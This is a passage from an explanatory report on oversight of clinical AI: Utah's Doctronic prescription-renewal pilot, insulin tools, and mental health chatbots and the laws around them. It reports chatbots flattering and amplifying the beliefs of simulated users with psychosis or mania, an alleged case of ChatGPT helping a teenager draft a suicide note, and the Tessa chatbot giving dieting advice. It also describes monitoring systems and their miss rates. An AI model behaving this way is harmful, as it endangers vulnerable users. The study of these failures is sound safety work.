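The plan for the second phase is also unclear. Under the agreement, physicians would review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it was made, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. That would leave most wrong renewals unexamined.

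### What the early data show

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Converted to 100 typical requests, they look like this:

| What happened | Approximate number of requests |
|---|---:|
| Program recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second approved | 4 |
| Neither physician approved the program's recommendation | 2 |
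| Program escalated and the physician thought this was right | 19 |
| Program escalated and the physician thought this was too cautious | 9 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. Because the second physician reviewed only the disputed cases, that review could not lower the agreement rate. If a second physician had also reviewed the undisputed cases and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved about 83% of the recommended renewals.

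The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the program had collected, so they could have made the same mistakes it did. The state has started an independent review, which would be more informative if its reviewers could see laboratory results and contact some of the patients. The American College of Physicians has argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that the program is safe to use independently.

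Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated unnecessarily. That would help some patients, but the system could then also approve cases that needed a physician. According to TechTarget, the state welcomed the caution and was in no hurry to reduce it.

From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter, according to figures that were public by October. Nonalgorithmic cites these figures from reporting by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. The share is far below the 72% that the program recommended for renewal in the earlier data. The two percentages may measure different things, since some people may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on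 the list.

### Safety without a comparison group

Doctronic has reported no adverse events. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its analyses, Doctronic rated its program's disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the program found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the program's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

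This is mildly reassuring, but even if 600 completed renewals led to no serious injuries, the true rate could still be about 1 in 200. The calculation also assumes that Doctronic would hear of every injury, and the agreement requires it to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of. A patient who bleeds may go to an emergency department without mentioning Doctronic. Their regular doctor may not know about the renewal either, because the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The renewal does appear in Surescripts if the doctor looks there.

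More importantly, the pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch, with physicians approving every renewal. The results so far therefore don't show how the program performs alone, since a good safety record could be due to the program or the physicians.

The data also can't show whether the service improves health. The state cites estimates that not taking prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year, but a renewal prevents harm only if the patient would otherwise have gone without the drug. People who choose an online service may also be healthier or more organised than those who don't, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that it can't yet measure this self-selection. The state says there was no robust evidence of benefit at three months because it had planned to measure most outcomes later.

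A fairer trial would randomly assign willing patients to the program or to a telehealth doctor, then compare missed doses, emergency visits and deaths. It would need to be much larger than the pilot. If 0.5% of patients normally had a drug-related emergency within 90 days and the program doubled that rate, the trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Insurance and hospital records could supply the outcomes, including for patients who never contacted Doctronic again.

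Utah has expanded its experiment without waiting for such evidence. Its pilots now include Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). August AI is moving into renewals for long-term conditions and Nolla into first prescriptions for acne (Yesil, 2026, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*). A first prescription is a larger step than a renewal because no clinician has already decided that the drug suits the patient, so even perfect results from Doctronic would be weak evidence that Nolla is safe.

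### A language model with a fixed protocol

UpDoc's insulin tool uses its language model more narrowly, because a fixed protocol sets the dose. A simple protocol might add two units if fasting glucose has been above target for three days, and reduce the dose after any dangerously low reading. A developer can test such rules on every plausible combination of readings, but can't test every possible free conversation.

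The conversation can still introduce errors. If a patient says their glucose is 115 and the model records 150, the protocol may give the wrong dose even though it works as designed. But the program can read the number back to the patient, who is well placed to notice the mistake even without knowing anything about dosing. A cap on how much the dose can change at once would limit the harm if they missed it.

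A clinician supervises UpDoc, so it isn't evidence that a language model can safely prescribe alone. The 2023 trial in which a voice assistant adjusted insulin had only 32 patients, 16 of whom used the assistant. Even if none of those 16 had suffered serious harm, the true rate could have been as high as 17%. The design makes errors easier to find and contain, but only a much larger study could show how often patients are harmed.

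### What separates the good records from the uncertain ones

All of these tools, including Doctronic's, limit their task in some way. They differ more in where they get their information and whether anyone can check their decisions against something better than another opinion.

| Tool | Main input | Independent check on its decisions | What happens when it is unsure or lacks data |
|---|---|---|---|
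| Defibrillator | Heart rhythm from the pads | Experts' labels on recorded rhythms | No shock, and the bystander continues CPR |
| Insulin pump | Glucose sensor | Later glucose readings | Returns to a preset dose rate |
| Eye screening | Retinal photographs | Specialists' grading of the images | Staff retake the photographs or refer the patient |
| Chest X-ray reporting | X-ray image | A panel of radiologists | A radiologist reads the image |
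| UpDoc | Conversation about insulin treatment | The fixed dosing protocol | A supervising clinician can step in |
| Doctronic | Patient's answers, a label and pharmacy records | Mostly physicians reading the same information | A physician decides |

The AED and the insulin pump have the strongest evidence because trials tracked patients' outcomes. Eye screening has good evidence of accuracy and of getting more people examined, but weaker evidence that it saves sight. Chest X-ray reporting has good accuracy figures but little published evidence on what happens to patients after an autonomous report. Doctronic has neither an independent measure of accuracy nor reliable follow-up, and its program relies most on what patients remember and choose to report.

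Doctronic could fix part of this without putting a physician back into every case. It could require a recent kidney test before renewing drugs that are dangerous for patients with failing kidneys, and ask every patient on a blood thinner about bleeding a few weeks after renewal. Utah could match renewals to hospital records. These steps would add some cost to a $4 renewal, but they would help the state decide which drugs the program can renew on its own.

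## Mental health tools, where harm can build up over many conversations

A prescription renewal is a single decision, and a physician can judge afterwards whether it was right. A mental health chatbot may exchange hundreds of messages with the same person over several weeks, and that person can get worse even if a reviewer would approve each reply on its own.

Suppose someone is entering a manic episode, in which people feel unusually confident, sleep little and take large risks. They ask a chatbot to improve a business plan at midnight, help with a loan application at two, and write a resignation letter at four. Most people who make these requests are better off with the help, but this person may lose their job and savings. A reviewer who saw only the resignation letter would find nothing wrong.

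The consequence of a wrong output is hard to rate when no single output is clearly wrong. The FDA's idea of assessing risk over realistic conversations would help here, because all the evidence is in one night's chat. It would help less if the requests came on different days in separate conversations.

Illness can also change two of the three factors at once. Mania makes risky plans look sensible, psychosis makes coincidences look meaningful, and depression makes hopeless conclusions look accurate. Lay users already struggle to judge medical chatbots when they are well, and they may be least able to recognise a bad reply when they are ill, which is also when it could hurt them most.

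Averages can understate harm when the users least likely to catch bad replies are also the most likely to be harmed by them. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 bad replies to users who are fairly well. Those users catch 60% of the bad replies, and 1% of the rest do serious harm. The chatbot gives another 100 bad replies to users in crisis, who catch 10%, and 20% of the rest do serious harm. The expected total is about 22 serious harms, 18 of them among the users in crisis. Multiplying the overall averages (45% uncaught, 2.9% seriously harmful) would give only 13.

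### Wellness products that people use as therapy

In November 2025, the American Psychological Association (APA) published a health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps. According to the advisory, general-purpose chatbots weren't made to deliver mental health care and wellness apps weren't designed to treat psychological disorders, but people often use both for those purposes. Regulators don't classify these products as medical devices because the companies don't claim to treat anything.

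The APA also warns about dependence. Many chatbots tend to agree with and flatter users, which is pleasant but can reinforce distorted beliefs or help someone avoid a problem. A therapist would sometimes challenge the same person. The advisory cites a finding that 33% of teenagers would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person.

Some families have gone to court. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a widely reported case in which ChatGPT is alleged to have discouraged a teenager from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and to have helped him draft a suicide note. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the teenager's death. Such cases can show how a conversation might go wrong, but not how often chatbots cause or prevent deaths. Chatbots have so many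 users that some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect.

### Two scales for mental health AI

*AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, Plessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for language-based systems in psychiatry, psychotherapy and counselling, based on what a system can do and how long it can keep track of a patient.

| Level | What the system can do | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
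| 1. Knowledge | Answer exam questions and give general information | None specified, because it delivers no therapy |
| 2. Elementary | Use single techniques, such as questioning a negative thought, within one session | A therapist structures and oversees the treatment |
| 3. Integration | Connect techniques over several weeks and form a basic picture of the patient | Continuous, and not for complex cases |
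| 4. Saturation | Deliver most of a standard course of treatment | Occasional, for crises, ethical problems and unusual cases |
| 5. Mastery | Treat almost any case, including rare ones | In theory none, but no such system exists |

In *Making AI Safe for Mental Health Use*, the psychiatrist Grant Brenner proposes six AI Safety Levels for Mental Health. He adapted the idea from the AI company Anthropic, which ties its safety measures to how dangerous a model could be. Brenner calls his version preliminary and wants an expert panel to develop common standards.

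| Level | Type of system | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General-purpose AI with no mental health function | Basic ethics guidelines |
| 2 | Educational content | Disclaimers, expert review and no personalised advice |
| 3 | Supportive conversation and mood tracking | Human oversight, and no use in high-acuity settings |
| 4 | Decision support and structured assessments | Licensed professionals only, with clinical validation and transparent algorithms |
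| 5 | Personalised therapeutic guidance | Care shared with a clinician, mandatory oversight and restricted autonomy |
| 6 | Experimental systems with unknown capabilities | Research only, with international oversight and moratoriums on deployment |

Schuster and colleagues' scale measures competence, so oversight falls as you go up it. Oversight rises as you go up Brenner's scale, which measures how much a product is meant to do. The most worrying product would be low on Schuster's scale and high on Brenner's, offering personal therapy without being able to follow a patient from one week to the next. Schuster and colleagues recognise that developers can give a simple system a great deal of autonomy with patients. They also warn that technical ability doesn't guarantee effective treatment, which depends partly on the patient's motivation and relationship with the therapist.

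Brenner's first level has a serious gap. ChatGPT would seem to belong there, with no mental health restrictions. Yet *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey of US adults with self-reported mental health conditions, nearly half of those who used language models had used them for psychological support. A scale based on a product's intended use will miss much of the risk unless someone also checks how people use the product.

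### Simulated users with real vulnerabilities

Researchers can't ethically give people with psychosis a chatbot to see whether it makes them worse, so *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play the users. Each simulated user in the audit, called SIM-VAIL, had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also wanted one of six things from the chatbot, such as agreement with their beliefs, a close relationship or permission to do something risky.

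That made 30 types of user. Each type talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama from 2025 or earlier. Another language model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Among simulated users with mental health conditions, chatbots gave the most concerning replies to those with psychosis or mania and the least concerning to those with OCD. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply for psychosis and mania. Healthy simulated users who made the same kinds of requests got much less concerning replies, so the results don't just reflect chatbots behaving badly with everyone.

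Weilnhammer and colleagues call the underlying pattern a "Vulnerability Amplifying Interaction Loop". A chatbot response that is usually supportive, such as validating a feeling, strengthens the thinking behind the person's illness. The person then says something more extreme, and the chatbot supports that too.

Two further experiments tested whether changing one message could interrupt the loop. Both targeted the first chatbot reply in a conversation to score 7 or more. Rewriting the user's message just before it to be calmer made the chatbot's reply much less concerning. Replacing the chatbot's reply with a safer one made its later replies safer too, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. These results support stepping in early.

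Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest and Grok 4 highest. Claude models also played the users and did the scoring, which could have favoured Claude, but Sonnet 4.5 still scored lowest when the researchers used GPT-5 for both jobs.

The audit can't show how often real users come to harm. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so some of the rise over time may come from users pushing harder. The researchers also tested the underlying models without the extra safeguards that a consumer app may have. Two of the researchers work for or advise Microsoft AI, which paid for the part of the study that used human raters. Microsoft's Copilot wasn't among the nine chatbots.

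Twenty-seven clinicians rated samples of the conversations, and their scores for the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. The automated judge's scores correlated slightly better with individual clinicians' scores, at 0.49. So if a company asks one clinician whether a reply is concerning, another clinician may give a different answer.

### The Therabot trial

The best evidence that a generative chatbot can help comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025), which tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted the Therabot group to chat every day for four weeks, and they could use it when they liked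 for another four.

After eight weeks, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in Therabot users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating disorder group, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list.

The percentages include improvement that would have happened anyway. On a 27-point depression questionnaire, scores fell by an average of 7.9 points for people using Therabot and 4.2 points for those on the waiting list, so Therabot may account for only about half of the change. A waiting list is also an easy comparison. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychologist Robert Levenson points out that such trials almost always find that something is better than nothing.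 The Dartmouth team compared its results with those of ordinary outpatient therapy, but the trial had no group treated by human therapists.

Staff also monitored everything that Therabot wrote. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, that participants had already received.

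Thirteen corrections in a trial where participants sent an average of 260 messages each works out at roughly one correction for every 2,100 messages. At that rate, someone who sends 260 messages has about a 12% chance of getting at least one bad reply. An error rate that is very low per message can therefore affect many users.

Olisaeloka and colleagues report that the trial also excluded some of the people most at risk, namely those with suicidal ideation, severe depression, mania or psychosis. SIM-VAIL found the worst behaviour with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, so we can learn little from Therabot's results about the cases that worry psychiatrists most.

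Heinz said after the trial that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Therabot ran on models that are now very old, and a newer model would probably need fewer corrections. But the trial can't establish that, or what would have happened without the staff.

### Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot

In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell asked a chatbot called Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was promoting Tessa while it closed its long-running helpline. Tessa soon suggested that Maxwell lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). A dietitian might give similar advice to many people, but it can worsen an eating disorder.

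Researchers built and tested Tessa as a program that could give only prewritten answers. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that could generate new ones, so people were no longer using the version that researchers had tested. Cass said that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would never have approved.

An earlier warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder organisation sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa telling her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Someone removed the wording, but Cass and the original researchers later disagreed about who had written it. Cass said NEDA reported another bad answer in early 2023, this time from the generative feature. NEDA's chief executive said she didn't know which incident Cass meant.

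Tessa also missed signs of distress. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* describes a user who wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends. The chatbot told them to keep recognising their great qualities.

NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots, so it was able to suspend the system quickly, but there was no way to find the problem before she reported it. Neither organisation seems to have required new testing when the software changed, and the earlier complaints didn't lead to a wider check. Maxwell recognised the danger because she had recovered from an eating disorder and worked as a consultant in the field, but someone who was still ill might have welcomed the advice and told nobody.

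It isn't clear how much harm Tessa did. Gizmodo noted that outsiders couldn't tell how many of its 2,500 users had received similar replies. A review of the stored conversations could have answered that question.

### Laws on AI therapy

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Since August 2025, only licensed professionals may provide therapy there. They can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, and to draft treatment plans that they then review and approve. But they can't let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, detect clients' emotions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

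This goes further than requiring a clinician to decide every consequential case. It appears to rule out a service that works as the Therabot trial did, even if a psychologist reads every message. However, the law is aimed at products and people offering therapy, so it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that makes no such offer, even if someone regularly uses it as a therapist.

Other states have chosen different rules:

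| State | In force since | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Stops companies from presenting AI as able to provide professional mental health care |
| New York | November 2025 | Requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they are talking to AI |
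| California | January 2026 | Sets similar rules for companion chatbots, with extra protection for children and a right to sue |

The New York and California laws deal better with products that people use differently from how they are labeled, because they cover chatbots that people treat as companions, whether or not a company calls them therapy. But their crisis rules depend on users expressing suicidal thoughts, so they would do little for the manic user with the resignation letter.

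The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, when the agency had not yet authorised any such device. It considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with depression, then riskier versions, including one available without a prescription. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that its recommendations emphasised safety monitoring after release, a definition of adverse events specific to AI, and a way to transfer users in crisis to a person. The committee only advises the FDA, and it discussed medical devices, so a company that sold the same chatbot as a wellness product could avoid any resulting requirements.

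To close that gap, the APA asks policymakers to regulate these products according to how the public uses them, with standards for each type, and to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. It says people shouldn't use the products to replace a therapist, but accepts that they may be useful alongside one. That position fits the evidence better than Illinois's ban, although it offers little to someone who has no therapist.

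### The case against bans

The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider, according to Nicholas Jacobson, the Therabot trial's senior author. Up to 85% of people with mental disorders receive no care, and the shortages are worst in low- and middle-income countries. Schuster and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 people in Ukraine, in which 3.9% had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist and 2.8% had turned to a language model for psychological support.

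Besides cost and distance, shame can keep people from asking for help. The APA acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for a young person in an unsafe home. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group weren't receiving any other treatment, and Dartmouth reports that use sometimes rose in the middle of the night, when few therapists are available.

A state ban could also make people less safe if it blocks purpose-built chatbots but leaves general-purpose ones available, because people may switch to a product with less clinical testing. This is probably the best argument against Illinois's approach, but to test it, researchers would need to measure what people there did after the law took effect.

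The access argument assumes that users would otherwise get no care. That will be true for some, but others might put off seeing a therapist because the chatbot makes them feel slightly better. Schuster and colleagues also expect programs with a therapist to remain more effective on average than those without one. In the American Academy's publication, the law professor Hank Greely suggests that AI could be miraculous for some patient groups and disastrous for others. A rule that allowed chatbots for mild anxiety but not for psychosis would preserve much of the benefit, as long as the chatbots could tell the two apart.

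### Detecting risk without reading everything

A staff member can read every message sent to 106 people, but not to 100 million. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 purpose-built chatbots and found that most studies reported no human monitoring during use. Only two reported a formal process for tracking adverse events, and none defined the term. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest software could sort conversations by risk so that people read only the most worrying ones.

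Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested such a system, which works in three steps:

1. A small model reads each new message together with the earlier ones and looks for signs that the user may harm themselves or others.
2. If it finds any, a second model checks whether the risk is real, since people also use figures of speech and talk about the past.
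3. If the second model agrees, the system gives the chatbot a protocol for its reply, such as asking about safety and offering crisis services.

In simulated conversations, this raised the estimated share of appropriate crisis responses, as judged by psychologists, from 63% to 89% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 88% for a smaller open model. The system detected 92% of the unsafe conversations but only 57% of the individual messages that psychologists considered risky. Of 264 unsafe conversations, it flagged 55 at least two turns after the psychologists did and missed 21. The researchers work for Sword Health, a digital health company. Risk may also be harder to detect in real users than in simulated ones.

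An outside monitor is another option. Szoke and colleagues argue that a chatbot shouldn't monitor its own safety, and built a separate program to check whole conversations. On 100 transcripts written by clinicians, it was particularly good at detecting users' thoughts of self-harm, but its detection rate ranged from 55% to 100% across the eight types of risk it checked for. Slowly growing delusions were not among them.

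### Missed cases and false alarms

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when few users are at risk. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* gives an estimate that 1.2 million chatbot users a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent. That matches figures OpenAI published in October 2025, when it put the share at 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users.

Suppose a service has a million weekly users, 1,500 of whom are at risk. A detector that recognises 92% of them will find 1,380 and miss 120. The table shows the effect of different false alarm rates if a person spends five minutes on each alarm and works 40 hours a week.

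| Safe users wrongly flagged | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | about 150,000 | 0.9% | 315 |
| 2% | about 20,000 | 6% | 44 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 58% | 5 |

Areias and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 15% of the 136 safe conversations, all of which were about distress. The rate would be far lower in conversations about everyday topics such as recipes. None of the safe conversations set off a self-harm alarm, but the true rate of false self-harm alarms could still be about 2%.

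A false alarm usually does less harm than a missed case, which may end in a death, but there can be thousands of false alarms for each missed case. Someone who wants to talk about feeling hopeless may get only a crisis line number, and may then stop mentioning it. One chatbot in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review blocks further use of the app when it detects a safety concern, which could leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

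The right balance depends on what happens after an alarm. Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan (2024), in *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare*, ask whether a system should only talk to a suicidal user or also contact relatives, call an ambulance and prepare documents for involuntary hospital treatment. A company can tolerate many false alarms if the chatbot only asks a gentle question in response, but it needs to be much surer before sending someone to the user's home.

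For this reason, it makes sense to escalate in stages and involve a person before anything coercive happens. In a small supervised pilot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none was serious enough for a phone call. The pilot excluded higher-risk users, so a public service would probably lead to more alerts and calls.

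Reviewers have to sample conversations to find the cases the detector misses. Choosing them at random is unlikely to work, because a reviewer who checked 1,000 unflagged users in the example would have only about a 13% chance of including any of the 120 missed cases. Reviewers would do better to focus on people who suddenly start using the chatbot much more, talk to it through the night or return repeatedly to the same belief. They would also need to read each person's conversations in order, which is a serious intrusion if the user thought those conversations were private.

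Reviewers also need to look beyond the rules the developer wrote in advance. *Safety and User Experience* reports that researchers checked all the generated text in a trial of the chatbot Woebot and found no failures of its predefined guardrails. Yet Olisaeloka and colleagues report four undesirable replies in the trial, including one that endorsed being hungover.

Simulated users avoid the privacy problem and can be given illnesses that trials leave out. A company could test its chatbot with hundreds of them before every update and have clinicians read the conversations that go wrong. If Cass had done this in 2022 with simulated users who had eating disorders, it might have found the diet advice before Maxwell did.

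## How to set oversight and explanation for a particular tool

Researchers tested one version of Tessa, but the public used another, so oversight that suited the first may not have suited the second. Matching oversight to risk therefore requires rating a tool before patients use it and updating the rating when the tool changes. Having a clinician decide every consequential case leaves less to rate, but someone still has to define which cases are consequential.

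### A scale for tasks, not products

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides clinical autonomy into five levels. The examples below involve a hypothetical hospital patient with low potassium.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the result beside earlier ones |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests a potassium supplement |
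| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order for a doctor to approve |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Places the order itself if the result is within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's potassium for weeks, changing the plan as results arrive |

The "action-enablement boundary" lies between A1 and A2. Below it, a doctor who agrees with a suggestion still has to write the order, and so thinks about the dose again. Above it, the order is ready and may need only a click, so Liu and Liu require explicit, informed approval of each case before the system can act.

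The "delegation boundary" lies between A2 and A3, where the system starts to act without anyone approving the case at the time. Other scales put the main change in about the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats its Level 3 as the point where advice turns into delegated action, and Festor and colleagues shift responsibility to the AI between their levels 2 and 3. It is probably more important for scales to agree on this boundary than on the number of levels.

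Liu and Liu rate each task and action within a particular workflow, because one product can work at several levels. A prescription-renewal program might renew a statin by itself (A3) but only prepare an apixaban renewal for a physician (A2). A single rating for the product would be too strict for one drug or too lax for the other. But a program that can renew, refuse or escalate each of 190 medicines would need 570 ratings, so in practice someone would have to group the drugs, and people could disagree about the groups.

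Each permission would go into an "automation scope of practice", a record of what the system may do and under what conditions, similar to the scopes of practice for doctors and nurses. The record has to be exact, since accounts of the Utah pilot differ. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* counts the first 250 reviews by drug class, while the draft agreement counts them by patient.

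An "autonomy safety case" would then justify each permission with evidence from the setting where the system will work, and list the remaining risks. If the justification for an action depends on recent kidney tests and the connection to the laboratory fails, the system should withhold the action, drop to a lower level of autonomy or stop. Liu and Liu add that more autonomy is optional, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level permanently.

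Like the earlier scales, this one measures only autonomy. Deciding how much oversight a tool needs also requires considering what could go wrong and who would notice.

### Six steps

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* points out that existing frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should grow with autonomy. A hospital, developer or regulator could work it out in this order:

1. Define the task and the user. "Supports heart patients" is too vague to rate. "Renews apixaban for 30 days for adults who already take it, using their own answers" is specific enough.
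2. Describe the worst credible failure and how soon it would show. Leave out far-fetched chains of events, or every tool will seem able to kill someone.
3. Estimate who could catch the failure in time, and what information they would have. Use a measured catch rate if possible. Without one, a third is a reasonable guess for errors that a clinician can find only by thinking about the case.
4. Choose the form of oversight, which may differ between outputs of the same tool.
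5. Choose the explanation that the person in step 3 needs to recognise the failure.
6. Set the conditions for stopping or stepping down to a lower level, and name someone who can do it without asking the manufacturer.

For the second step, Liu and Liu (2026) offer a useful test in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*. They wrote it for machines that move patients or assist in surgery. They would limit a machine's authority according to whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or treat its effects, and contain the damage. A wrongly booked appointment easily meets these conditions, but an insulin overdose during sleep may go undetected. A good accuracy record is necessary under this approach, but even a very accurate system shouldn't be allowed to take an action whose failures nobody could recover from.

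### Release, confirm or escalate

A tool doesn't need the same oversight for everything it produces. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes letting AI handle some cases alone and support clinicians in others. *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a service decide before launch which exercise advice it can release with standard safeguards, which a professional must confirm, and which should trigger escalation.

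General tips on walking could go straight to the user. A physiotherapist might confirm a plan for heavier squats after a knee replacement, and chest pain during exercise would trigger escalation. Pan and colleagues pay most attention to advice that sets a personal dose, that could be dangerous for someone with a particular condition, or that people are likely to follow before a professional sees it. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes the same three levels for kidney care.

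"Confirm" has to mean more than a signature. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends placing human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions instead of adding a nominal review at the end. A draft Utah law of 24 November goes into more detail, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before it reached them, and could change or reject it. The draft excludes:

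- auditing only some of the outputs
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- verifying merely that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork
- releasing the output by default if no clinician blocks it
- review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or missing the facts needed to judge the case.

Under these rules, neither Doctronic's planned after-the-fact review of renewals nor its monthly sample would count as meaningful review. Tools that act without meaningful review could operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement with the state, as Doctronic does now. The rule that review by overloaded clinicians doesn't count will probably be the hardest to enforce, because a hospital and a regulator can easily disagree about how many outputs are too many for a clinician to review.

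Pan and colleagues recommend that the explanation show the evidence behind the advice, what could make it unsafe, why the system chose it, and any reasonable alternatives. The safety warnings look most useful because they help people recognize when not to follow the advice. Showing alternatives may backfire, since radiologists who saw five diagnoses followed wrong advice more often than those who saw one.

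A clinician also needs to know how often the tool raises false alarms, partly so that they feel free to disagree with it. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, compared with 48.8% of those who were also told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to follow every flag unless the hospital has recorded the false alarm rate.

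### What patients want to know

Patients may want an explanation even when they aren't the ones checking the output. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine hospital sites in one US health network, and interviewed 20 of them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement was 4.48 that all patients should be told how AI is used in their care, and 1.38 that AI should have sole responsibility for treatment decisions. Respondents were close to neutral (3.33) on a right to opt out.

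Stein and colleagues propose three tiers:

| Tier | What the patient receives | What the patient decides | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A written notice, for example on a website | Nothing | Low-risk, reliable tools |
| Assent | Notice that staff will use AI if the patient agrees | Whether to agree | Medium-risk tools, such as AI scribes |
| Informed consent | A discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives | Whether to consent or refuse | High-risk tools, and medium-risk ones if refusing would add risk |

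A tool belongs in a higher tier if it is more autonomous or if it carries a high risk of automation bias, since a doctor who always defers to it gives the patient little protection. Stein and colleagues put less weight on explaining how a model works. They note that most physicians can't explain exactly how a CT scanner works but trust it because it is reliable.

The tiers are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. Twenty of the 21 participants were white, and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree. Google's Gemini did the first round of coding on the interviews. When three researchers independently coded three of the transcripts, their agreement was only fair (average kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The survey also didn't ask people to choose between a decision by AI and no care, which is the choice supporters of autonomy have in mind.

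Consent gives patients a say but doesn't make a tool safer. A patient who agrees to let a program renew their prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner, is no better at recognising internal bleeding than before.

### A hospital risk score

Suppose a hospital buys a program that estimates which inpatients will die within three months, so that doctors can offer them a conversation about palliative care. The program only informs doctors, so it ranks low on autonomy. Stein and colleagues describe how it could still do serious harm if a doctor in an acute ward took a high score as a sign that treatment is futile and withheld treatment that would have helped.

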